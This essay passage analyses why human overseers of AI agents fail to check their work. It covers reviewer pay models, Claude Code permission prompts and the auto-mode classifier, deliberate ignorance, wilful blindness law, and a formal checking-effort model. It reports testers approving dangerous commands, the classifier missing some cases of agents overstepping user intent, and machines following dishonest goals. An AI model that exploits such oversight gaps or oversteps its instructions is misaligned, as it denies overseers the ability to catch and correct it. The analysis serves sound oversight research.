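At an error rate of 10 per cent, the firm pays $10 to save $50. At 1 per cent, reading is still worth five times the effort it takes, but the firm gives up on review because it would have to pay the reviewer $100 to save $5. Nearly all of that money would reward decisions the AI system got right by itself. At 0.1 per cent, reading costs more than it saves, so the firm would be right not to want it.

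The paradox does not depend on these numbers. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI system's error rate. They also find that any payment based only on accuracy, including a bonus for reaching a target, must still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. As the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the minimum payment increases a hundredfold in the first case but only threefold in the second, if the reviewer is indifferent to risk.

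Some firms may be able to avoid the problem. The proof of the wider result requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, but a firm that knew the rate could judge its reviewers on large batches. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a careless reviewer leaves about a hundred errors in 10,000 decisions and a careful one leaves almost none. A bonus for a clean batch would distinguish between them, and it need not be much more than enough to compensate a reviewer for the effort. This works if errors come to light without a search. Otherwise, someone has to do the reviewer's job of searching the batch for them.

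Yin and colleagues also assume that pay cannot fall below zero. If a firm could fine reviewers $100 for each missed error, it would not need to pay them $100 for each right decision, but few reviewers would accept those terms.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Bastani and Cachon expect rational firms to respond to the paradox by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last idea appeared earlier in economics. Athey, Bryan and Gans find in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the reliability of its AI.

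Yin and colleagues propose keeping the reliable system and planting errors in some of its drafts. The firm pays the reviewer a bonus only for correcting a planted error. With planted errors in 5 per cent of drafts and $20 for each one corrected, careful reading earns the reviewer an average of $1 per draft, whatever the system's own error rate. In the example with a 1 per cent error rate, the firm now spends about $1, plus the cost of planting the errors, to save $5.

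The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors without reading closely, since they would then ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI system's own past mistakes, which look like any other. They tested the scheme only in simulations that assume reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts, so the results don't show how real reviewers would behave. The scheme also needs a principal who wants someone to find the errors, and Martin has no one above him who would slip a false contract into his reports and pay him for spotting it.

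### What people approve in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents.

Lack of interest would produce this contrast. Rejecting a bad plan gets users a program closer to the one they wanted, but when they study a command, they usually learn that it was harmless. Plans are also easier to understand than commands, however, so capacity may explain some of the difference. And as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which even a perfectly attentive user would approve.

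Anthropic tested what users miss in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a feature in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

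| Who checked | Share of dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Auto mode | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode's performance did not decline as sessions went on.

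The testers' decline is the best evidence in the study that attention matters. A command is no harder to read after fifty prompts than after five, and the testers still knew how to program. Each harmless prompt gave them more reason to expect the next to be harmless, so rational inattention could explain the decline. They may also have grown tired. Neither explains why about 83 per cent of testers missed the command before they had seen many prompts. They may have had too little reason to read from the start, or they may have read the command without recognising the danger. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, but does not report testing whether people with a strong reason to look could recognise the danger.

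The testers also had unusually little to lose, because they worked in a test environment where a deleted file would not have been their own. The experiment is therefore useful for studying overseers with almost no stake in the outcome, but it is a poor guide to how someone would treat a command that might erase their own company's database. On the other hand, people are often more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

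Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had a stake in the result. It also compared auto mode with people who click through prompts, not with careful reviewers. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The same post says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Both posts recommend human review where the stakes are high.

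Anthropic's data on ordinary use avoid the problem of the artificial setting. About 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions begin with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work because users chose their own settings.

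### When it is right not to look

If one permission prompt in a thousand is dangerous and reading a prompt carefully takes twenty seconds, a user would have to read for about five and a half hours to find one dangerous command. That effort is worthwhile if the command would erase a company's records, but not if it would delete a scratch file. Some inattention is therefore not a failure, even though it meets the definition of a lack of interest.

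The case for leaving some work unchecked is stronger when reviewers are scarce. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, points out that a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile part. His mathematical model for distributing limited oversight concentrates supervised work on tasks that the agent gets right about three times in four. Review seldom finds anything when the agent is nearly always right, and it adds little when the agent is usually wrong, because most of the output needs redoing anyway. Azevedo, an independent researcher working alone, tested the model mainly in simulations, and its basic version does not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. A principal would have to add that distinction, since a rare error can still deserve attention if it would be ruinous.

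Experiments with people support a similar division of labour. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that people put in less effort when an AI system makes a confident prediction. The best policy in the study lets the system decide the cases where it is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions adds almost nothing. The reduced effort may therefore do little harm if the system is confident in the right cases.

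Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to the severity of errors as well as their likelihood. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. A classifier checks commands that could reach other systems.

In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing which tasks an AI system handles reliably as a separate human skill. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to it and concentrate on the rest. But nobody learns where an agent goes wrong unless someone examines its work, and that knowledge can go out of date if an agent that was reliable last year has a different job this year.

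Good review can hide the same information. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the finished work is right. A principal who sees only the finished work might conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. Azevedo therefore argues that principals should decide how far to trust an agent from its uncorrected results. So even a principal with good reason to ignore most of an agent's work needs to check a sample of it, including some that looks safe.

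Whether inattention is efficient also depends on whose losses count. In the insurance example, reading a draft costs the firm $1 and, at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, saves it an average of 50 cents. If the firm's loss is the only one, it is right not to read. If each error also denies a sick person $5,000 of treatment, reading a draft prevents an average of $5.50 in losses, which is well above the $1 cost. But the firm's own saving is still 50 cents, so it has no more reason to read than before.

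## Deliberate ignorance: knowing would cost the principal something

Suppose again that Martin's agent pays suppliers late and some of them lay off staff, and that the delays earn the fund $60,000 a year. Martin suspects something like this, and he is decent enough to stop the delays if he were sure. Opening the report would then cost him $60,000 and take an hour of his time.

Deliberate ignorance means choosing not to know something because the knowledge itself would leave one worse off. Martin would lose by finding the problem, because discovery would end a profitable activity. In other cases, discovery would create a duty to act or take away an excuse.

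From outside, deliberate ignorance looks the same as rational inattention, because the principal leaves the report unopened either way. The difference shows when the information takes no effort to get or interpret. Suppose the agent offers to tell Martin in one sentence how the delays have affected the suppliers. He will accept if he has only been saving time, since the sentence takes five seconds to hear, but he will decline if he has been avoiding the answer.

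Declining free information is odd in standard decision theory. Someone who learns a useless fact can ignore it and act as they would have anyway, so learning it should never leave them worse off. Free information can leave someone worse off only if knowing it has effects of its own. Martin may be unable in good conscience to ignore what he hears, a court may treat him more harshly because he knew, or other people may behave differently once he knows.

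The offer is an imperfect test. Martin might decline because he expects the sentence to be trivial, or because he doesn't care about the suppliers, in which case he isn't avoiding anything. He might also accept because declining would look bad.

### Declining to learn who gets hurt

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much money they and a stranger receive. In the basic version, option A gave the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. About 74 per cent of dictators chose B.

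In another version, dictators could still see that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44 per cent did not. Among dictators whose hidden payments matched the basic version, about 38 per cent chose the fair option, roughly half the original share.

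Pure selfishness cannot easily explain why 44 per cent of dictators did not click. Someone who would take the $6 whatever happened to the stranger has no reason to click, but only about 26 per cent took it when they could see the consequences. Presumably some of those who did not click would have shared the money if they had known the consequences, and preferred not to find out. The groups were small, so the size of the difference between the two percentages is uncertain.

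Dana and colleagues suggest that people behave generously largely because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind design that also controlled for alternative explanations. Because the researchers couldn't connect participants with their choices, the dictators seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves rather than mainly trying to impress the researchers.

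Some dictators in the experiments may not have clicked simply because it took a little effort. The sums at stake were also small. A fund owner has far more to lose by learning the truth, but he may also have partners, auditors and journalists who would ask why he didn't find out. The experiments show that ordinary people will avoid free information when it might oblige them to be fair, but not how often people in charge of AI agents do the same.

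### Goals that leave the method open

A principal can also avoid knowledge at the start, by giving an instruction that doesn't mention how the agent should carry it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a study published in *Nature*, tested how the form of the instruction affects honesty. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more if the reported number was higher. Some reported it themselves, and others delegated the report to a machine in one of three ways:

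- Rules: the participant specified which number the machine should report for each roll.
- Training data: the participant chose whether the machine would learn from accurate or inflated reports.
- A goal: the participant told the machine how far to put profit ahead of honesty.

About 95 per cent of participants who reported the roll themselves were honest. The share fell to roughly 75 per cent among participants who wrote rules. Among those who set a goal, 12 to 16 per cent were honest, according to Neuroscience News. Köbis and colleagues also found more requests for cheating when participants chose training data. They found the same pattern whether delegation was required or optional, so it did not arise only because dishonest people were more likely to choose a machine.

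Participants who gave the machine rules had to plainly tell it to lie if they wanted to cheat, for example by having it report a six when the die showed a three. Those who gave it a goal only had to ask for profit, and the machine turned this into false reports. Köbis and colleagues also let participants give instructions in ordinary language. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

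This participant probably knew what the hint meant, as did many of those who asked for profit, since misreporting a die roll is almost the only way a machine can increase the profit from it. The experiment shows that people cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act, which isn't quite the same as wanting not to know about it. To measure deliberate ignorance, the researchers would have needed to let participants see the machine's reports for free and count how many refused.

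In business, a vague goal can leave a principal truly ignorant, because an agent can reach it in many ways and only some are harmful. Martin told his agent to grow the fund, and he could honestly say that he never thought about late payments. A human manager with the same instruction might have asked whether he really wanted to squeeze small suppliers, and he would have learned of the problem from the question alone. An agent that carries out the instruction without asking gives him no such warning. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that machines are also often more willing than people to follow fully dishonest instructions. A principal who hints at something improper is therefore less likely to meet a refusal that would force him to say what he meant.

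### Wilful blindness

Many laws punish people only for what they do knowingly. A courier who carries a sealed box of drugs without knowing what is inside has not knowingly transported drugs, so every courier would have a reason not to look. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts therefore treat some deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge.

The leading American statement of the doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It chose one made for sale outside the United States, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was copied. The lawyer failed to find SEB's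 patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company.

SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging others to infringe its patent. The Court held that this offence requires knowledge of the infringement. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent at first, but eight of the nine justices ruled that wilful blindness was enough. It requires defendants to "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and to "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The justices could think of no reason for keeping Pentalpha's lawyer uninformed except to let the company plead ignorance later.

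The Court distinguished wilful blindness from two less serious states of mind. Suppose Martin tells his agent to reduce the fund's tax bill, and the agent does so by filing false invoices.

| State of mind | Legal meaning | Martin's version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is aware of the fact | Reads about the false invoices and lets the agent continue |
| Wilful blindness | Believes the fact is highly probable and acts to avoid learning it | Strongly suspects them and tells the agent to leave invoices out of its reports |
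| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustified risk | Thinks there is a real chance of them and lets the agent continue |
| Negligence | Should have known of such a risk but did not | Never thinks about invoices, though a careful owner would have |

The lower court had found against Pentalpha because it showed "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected this test, because a risk can be known without being highly probable, and indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant.

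Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge because someone can think a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that people who avoid the truth are always as blameworthy as people who know it, since this may depend on their reasons. And he thought the doctrine was unnecessary, because a jury can treat efforts to avoid the evidence as a sign that the defendant already knew.

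In the law review article *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, Simons (2022) defends the doctrine in principle. He describes wilful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive, which together can be as bad as knowledge. But he finds the doctrine so inconsistent in practice that he wants courts to narrow it sharply or suspend it until researchers show that juries can apply it fairly. For example, courts usually don't say how probable a "high probability" is. Simons thinks the drafters of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, the source of the phrase, meant more than 50 per cent. He also notes that people can have good reasons not to inquire. A lawyer may be professionally obliged not to investigate her doubts about a client's testimony.

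### Is an unopened report a deliberate step?

The original Martin, who ignored his reports because the returns were good, was not wilfully blind. He didn't believe that a dangerous guarantee was highly probable, so he doesn't meet the first requirement. It is harder to judge a Martin who strongly suspects false invoices and does nothing except leave the reports unopened.

Several court decisions suggest that failing to investigate isn't enough to count as deliberate ignorance. Roberto Macias moved cash from the United States to Mexico for a drug cartel. He testified that he thought the money came from smuggling people, which he had done himself, and that he never asked. A jury convicted him of conspiring to distribute cocaine after the trial judge told them that deliberately avoiding the truth could count as knowledge. The appeals court ordered a new trial on that charge because, as Posner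 (2015) explained in *United States v. Roberto Macias*, there was no evidence that Macias had acted to avoid the truth. Posner wrote that someone who changes his usual route so that he won't see a house where he suspects criminal activity is actively avoiding the truth, while someone who simply fails to drive past the house is not.

A weekly report reaches Martin by default, just as his usual route takes him past a house. He would need a detour to avoid the house, but he can avoid reading the report by leaving it unopened. *Willful Blindness*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, says that in a 2019 patent case, *TC Technology v. Sprint*, a court found no wilful blindness when a company ignored several emails offering to sell it five patents. Martin's unopened reports are similar, but they come from his own agent and describe his own business, while the emails were unsolicited offers.

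The Ninth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, was less forgiving, and held that a jury could treat a man's failure to ask questions as deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, while people in the van talked audibly about unloading marijuana. The ruling sets no precedent, and the conversation in the van gave the jury unusually good reason to think he knew. Simons reports that the Seventh Circuit, Posner's own court, has also accepted a mere decision not to inquire as deliberate ignorance in some cases. He finds this troubling because such a decision is so hard to distinguish from a lack of curiosity.

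Posner thought that failing to ask might count as avoidance if it violated a duty, but Macias had no duty to find out where the cartel's money came from. A professional manager who runs a fund for 2,000 investors may well have such a duty, so leaving the reports unopened could be riskier for her than for someone who owns the whole fund.

An instruction not to report is much more dangerous for the principal than silence. In *Motiva v. HTC*, a patent owner alleged that HTC, an electronics company, had a policy of not reviewing other people's patents and told its employees to follow it. The judge held that creating such a policy is a deliberate action to avoid learning of infringement, according to the law firm JMBM's *Motiva v. HTC* (2019). He was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he had to assume that the allegations were true. Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced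 Damages* notes that other courts considering such policies that year reached mixed results. Companies adopted these policies because knowing about a patent could increase the damages they owed. A summary from Stanford Law School quotes Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri's conclusion that, for a potential infringer, "ignorance is bliss".

By the same reasoning, Martin would take a deliberate step if he told his agent to leave invoices out of its reports, delete its logs, or never explain how it saved tax. An AI agent will usually keep a dated record of these instructions, which is better evidence than a prosecutor can expect from a conversation in a van. But a principal who gives a vague goal from the start may never need to tell the agent to keep quiet. It is also unclear what such a principal believes. If his agent has signed several hundred contracts, he may be almost certain that something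 is wrong with one of them without suspecting any particular fact.

### When ignorance makes a threat believable

Principals sometimes have a good reason not to know how an agent is performing. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that a principal can be worse off when information about an agent's performance is easier to get, because the principal then finds it harder to commit to threats. The agents in the paper are people and firms, not AI systems.

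An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all job applicants are talented. Talented employees succeed 90 per cent of the time if they work hard and 50 per cent if they don't, while untalented employees succeed 20 per cent of the time. An employer says she will replace anyone who fails in the first year.

If the principal sees only results, she will keep her word and replace employees who fail, because doing so is in her interest. As long as talented employees work hard, only about one in nine employees who fail is talented, compared with half of new applicants. A talented employee therefore has a 10 per cent chance of losing the job after working hard and a 50 per cent chance after slacking.

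If the principal can easily find out who is talented, she would rather keep a talented employee who slacks and fails than take a chance on someone new. The employee can foresee this, so they have nothing to fear from slacking. The principal would do better if she could commit to staying ignorant, because her threat to replace employees who fail would deter slacking again.

This reason for ignorance mostly disappears when the AI agent is faithful. A faithful agent doesn't need the threat of dismissal to pursue its goal, so its principal loses no leverage by learning how it works. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) argues that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows. A faithful agent doesn't need that incentive because it already answers truthfully when its principal asks.

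The argument may still apply to people who deal with the agent. A company that rents an agent from a software firm might threaten to switch to another firm after a serious failure. If the company investigates and learns that its current firm is still the best available, it will probably stay, and the firm will have less reason to prevent the next failure. Martin's ignorance might also help him bargain. He might give in if he heard about the layoffs, but suppliers who know that he never hears their complaints have little reason to plead for earlier payment.

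These cases complicate the test of offering free information. The employer would refuse to learn which of her employees are talented, just as a guilty owner would refuse to hear about false invoices, but she has nothing to hide. She would refuse because her ignorance makes her employees work harder. A refusal shows that the principal would lose something by knowing, but someone still has to find out what the loss would be and who benefits from avoiding it.

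### Software that sets rents

Pricing software gives its users an unusually strong reason not to ask questions, because it can raise their profits in ways they might have to stop if they understood them. The software is much narrower than an AI agent that runs a fund, but the landlord who uses it is in a similar position to Martin.

Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats on the same street and charge $1,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600, some of his tenants move across the street, leaving him with 88, and his monthly income falls from $150,000 to $140,800. If both raise it, tenants have fewer places to go, so each landlord keeps 97 tenants and his income rises to $155,200.

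The landlords could agree to raise their rents together, but price fixing is illegal. Suppose instead that both use the same software, which calculates from both buildings' private records that each landlord can charge $1,600 and recommends that rent to both. The landlords haven't spoken to each other. Each sees a recommended rent and a larger income, and could ask the software company why the recommendation is so high. A landlord who asked might learn that it depends on his competitor's confidential data. He would then have to give up $5,200 a month or keep charging the higher rent, no longer able to say that he didn't know.

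The largest real dispute of this kind concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), say the companies conspired to fix prices and exchanged competitively sensitive information. In a separate lawsuit against six property managers, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

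Many of these disputes have ended in settlements. In May 2026, a federal judge approved an agreement between RealPage and the US Department of Justice (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage agreed to stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents but did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had already settled with several states for $7 million. In September, the District of Columbia agreed to settle with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Monterose, 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). In October, the court handling the renters' class action approved settlements worth nearly $360 million.

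None of these settlements is a finding that anyone broke the law. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the companies deny all wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The court later approved the settlements as fair and adequate for the renters, which did not require it to decide whether the landlords had colluded. North Carolina's own case was still active in May.

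The litigation doesn't establish that any landlord was deliberately ignorant either. The renters alleged a conspiracy, which would mean that the landlords knew roughly what they were doing, and the landlords denied it. The settlements leave other possibilities open. A landlord may have suspected that the software used competitors' data and avoided asking. He may have accepted its recommendations without questioning them because they made money. Or he may have asked and received an answer that he couldn't understand or check.

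The free-information test would distinguish between some of these landlords. Suppose RealPage had offered each of them a one-sentence explanation of whose data it used to recommend the rent. A landlord who had only been busy, or who had failed to understand the technical details, would have accepted it. Landlords who already knew and those who only suspected might both have refused it, to avoid a record of having been told.

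## Whether the two causes are separate: a model that contains both

One simple model can represent a landlord who couldn't understand how his software set the rent, another who was too busy to ask, and a third who was better off not knowing. It also shows when lack of capacity and lack of interest are separate causes and when they merge.

Huang and colleagues built the model to describe a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. A simplified version leaves out the choice between delegating and working by hand, and needs only four quantities:

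- *q* is the chance that the AI system has made an error.
- *B* is the overseer's stake in catching the error.
- α is the overseer's ability to detect errors.
- *c* is the cost of full effort, which means checking as thoroughly as the available time allows.

The overseer chooses an amount of effort, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (full). If there is an error, they catch it with probability 1 − e^(−α*s*), where e is about 2.718. The first minutes of checking find the obvious errors, and later minutes find fewer. If α is 2, for example, half effort catches 63 per cent of errors and full effort catches 86 per cent. The overseer's expected gain from checking is the value of the errors they catch minus the cost of their effort:

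*qB*(1 − e^(−α*s*)) − *cs*

### When checking repays the effort

The overseer adds effort as long as the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost. At zero effort, the marginal benefit is α*qB* and the marginal cost is *c*, so if α*qB* is no larger than *c*, the overseer doesn't check at all. This is rational inattention again, but now it also depends on the overseer's ability.

If α*qB* is larger than *c*, the overseer continues until the rate of gain, which shrinks to α*qB*e^(−α*s*), has fallen to *c*. At that point e^(−α*s*) equals *c*/(α*qB*), so the share of errors they catch is

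1 − *c*/(α*qB*)

This holds while the overseer is making less than full effort. At full effort, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−α) of errors, and a larger stake does not increase that fraction.

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 2 per cent of tasks, catching one is worth $1,000 to the overseer, a full check costs $50, and α is 2. Then α*qB* is $40, less than the $50 cost of a check, so the overseer doesn't check. The table shows what happens when ability or the stake changes.

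| | Ability, α | Stake, *B* | α*qB* | Effort | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | $1,000 | $40 | none | 0% |
| Better tool | 4 | $1,000 | $80 | 12% of full | 37.5% |
| Higher stake | 2 | $2,000 | $80 | 24% of full | 37.5% |
| No stake, or a negative one | any | $0 or less | $0 or less | none | 0% |
| Little ability, huge stake | 0.1 | $100,000 | $200 | full | 9.5% |

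Doubling either the overseer's ability or their stake raises the share of errors caught from zero to 37.5 per cent. The only difference is that the more able overseer needs half the effort. But at the extremes, one remedy cannot replace the other. An overseer who gains nothing from finding an error never looks for one, even with a perfect tool. Ruth is close to the position of an overseer with an α of 0.1 and $100,000 at stake, who tries as hard as possible but still misses nine errors in ten, and would miss just as many with $1 million at stake.

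### What a better tool can revive

The second premise of the argument about remedies was that tools for explaining or reporting an agent's actions raise only capacity. In the model, a better tool does raise α without changing *B*, but it can still make looking worthwhile for an overseer with a small stake.

Martin, for example, would need about 50 hours a year to read his reports in full, and he values that time at $10,000. If he thinks his $10 million fund has a one in ten thousand chance of collapsing, he expects reading to save him at most $1,000 a year. He will begin to read only if α is above 10. At α = 10, a tenth of the reading catches nearly two-thirds of problems. Suppose a tool that marks unusual guarantees in red raises α to 20. He would then spend just under two hours a year on the reports and have an even chance of catching the dangerous guarantee. He would file a marked-up diagram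 unread if it took an hour to study, but perhaps not if he could take it in at a glance.

A tool might also correct his belief about *q*. If he saw a warning that this week's contracts include an unlimited guarantee, he would learn that a collapse is more likely than he thought.

An overseer with less at stake needs a better tool before they start checking. In the example with a 2 per cent error rate, an overseer with $1,000 at stake starts checking when α passes 2.5. That threshold rises to 25 with $100 at stake and to 250 with $10 at stake. In the $10 case, the tool would have to reveal most errors for about 20 cents' worth of effort.

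If the overseer's stake is zero, no tool is good enough to make them look. If the stake is negative, a better tool gives them more reason not to look, because it makes an unwelcome discovery more likely. Martin stood to lose $60,000 a year if he learned that his agent paid suppliers late, so a clearer report would have made him more careful not to open it. Huang and colleagues assume that workers never lose by getting a task right, so a negative stake extends their model beyond what they studied.

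The second premise is therefore too strong. Tools can restore checking where the stake is small but positive, but not where it is zero or negative. The third premise, that a principal without interest will not use the added capacity, likewise holds only where the stake is zero or negative. Some principals who now ignore their agents would start checking them if it became easier, even without a law or a lawsuit to force them.

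### When a better checker does worse work

In the full model, the worker also decides whether to use the AI system at all, and this can reverse the effect of an improvement. Huang and colleagues assume that the employer has more to lose from a mistake than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. In their main example, the worker gets the task right 75 per cent of the time by hand, and the AI system 65 per cent. Each success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, counting both the reward for success and the loss from failure.

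A worker who delegates everything without checking saves the labour of doing the task but loses ten percentage points of success, worth 1.4 units to them. A worker who is poor at checking does everything by hand if the labour saved is worth slightly less than 1.4 units, and delegates everything without checking if it is worth slightly more. The success rate therefore drops directly from 75 to 65 per cent at that threshold.

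These jumps come from the decision to delegate. Once the worker has delegated, checking normally grows smoothly from zero as it becomes worthwhile. But Huang and colleagues find that checking can also start with a jump if a small amount of it achieves little. For example, an overseer who needs half an hour to reconstruct what an agent was doing might either spend an hour checking or not check at all.

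Greater ability to check can also make the work worse. The paper's figures imply that if doing the task by hand takes a worker 1.25 units of effort, raising their ability from 0.25 to 0.26 makes them switch from working by hand to delegating and checking. (This example uses a slightly different detection curve, so these values of α are not comparable with the earlier ones.) Their checks catch only about 23 per cent of the AI system's errors, and the success rate falls from 75 to 71 per cent. The worker accepts this because delegating saves labour. Their ability has to reach about 0.4 before the work is as good as it was by hand.

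A better AI system can do similar damage. Suppose the AI system's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, and doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of the worker's effort. Delegating without checking used to lose the worker 1.4 units' worth of success, which was more than the effort it saved. It now loses only 0.7, so a worker who is poor at checking stops working by hand, and the success rate of the finished work falls from 75 to 70 per cent. This particular loss disappears once the AI system is as good as the worker.

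Even when the worker always delegates, a more accurate AI system may save the overseer effort without reducing the number of errors that get through. In the simplified model, with $1,000 at stake, a check that costs $50 and an α of 2, errors remain in 2.5 per cent of tasks whether the AI system errs 10 per cent of the time, 2.5 per cent of the time or anywhere in between. The overseer catches 75 per cent of errors when the AI system's error rate is 10 per cent, catches half when it is 5 per cent, and stops checking when it is 2.5 per cent.

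Huang and colleagues also consider an employer who can observe checking and pay for it directly. In their example, full checking costs the worker 1 unit and the employer pays 0.2 units for it. More workers then check what they delegate, and fewer do worse work than they did by hand, although the benefit depends on their abilities. Paying more for successful results has mixed effects, partly because the employer gives up some of its gain from every success.

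In the simplified model, a payment for checking reduces the overseer's cost. At the starting point, where nobody checks, a payment of $25 for a full check has the same effect as halving its cost, and the overseer catches 37.5 per cent of errors. Unlike a tool, a payment can work even when the stake is zero, if it more than covers the cost of the effort. But because it rewards effort rather than errors found, someone with an α of 0.1 could collect the full payment honestly and still miss nine errors in ten. Someone with no stake could collect it by opening the log without reading it, unless the employer can detect this.

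### One radiologist's numbers

To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues estimated the ability of one clinician in Collab-CXR, a dataset in which clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The proportions they report correspond to 17 correct diagnoses in 38 cases for the clinician alone, 14 for the AI alone, and 15 for the clinician with the AI.

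From these results and the time the clinician spent, they calculate that the clinician worked at 90 per cent of full effort and caught 9.3 per cent of the AI system's errors, which implies an α of 0.108. The clinician would then be almost identical to the overseer in the table who has little ability and a huge stake.

However, the estimate is very fragile because it depends on the difference between 14 and 15 right answers, which is a single case. Huang and colleagues also excluded cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI answer, because their model does not allow for this kind of mistake. They inferred effort from time, so the method could misclassify lack of interest as lack of capacity if a clinician looked at the screen for a long time without paying attention. They present the calculation as an illustration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

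### Whether "cannot" only means "at too high a cost"

The model seems to support an objection to separating the two causes. Doubling α has the same effect on the share of errors caught as halving *c*, as long as the overseer is making less than full effort. A person with little ability is therefore much like a person who finds checking burdensome. Ruth could have understood the guarantee if she had paid an auditor or spent years studying. On this view, "she could not" only means "it would have taken too much money or time", and oversight always fails because someone decided that checking wasn't worth it.

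The objection holds across a large middle range. At the starting point, where nobody checks, raising the stake from $1,000 to $10,000 would lead the overseer to catch 86 per cent of errors. Raising α from 2 to 20, with the stake still at $1,000, would lead them to catch 87.5 per cent. Either remedy alone is enough, so it makes little sense to ask which cause was responsible for the failure.

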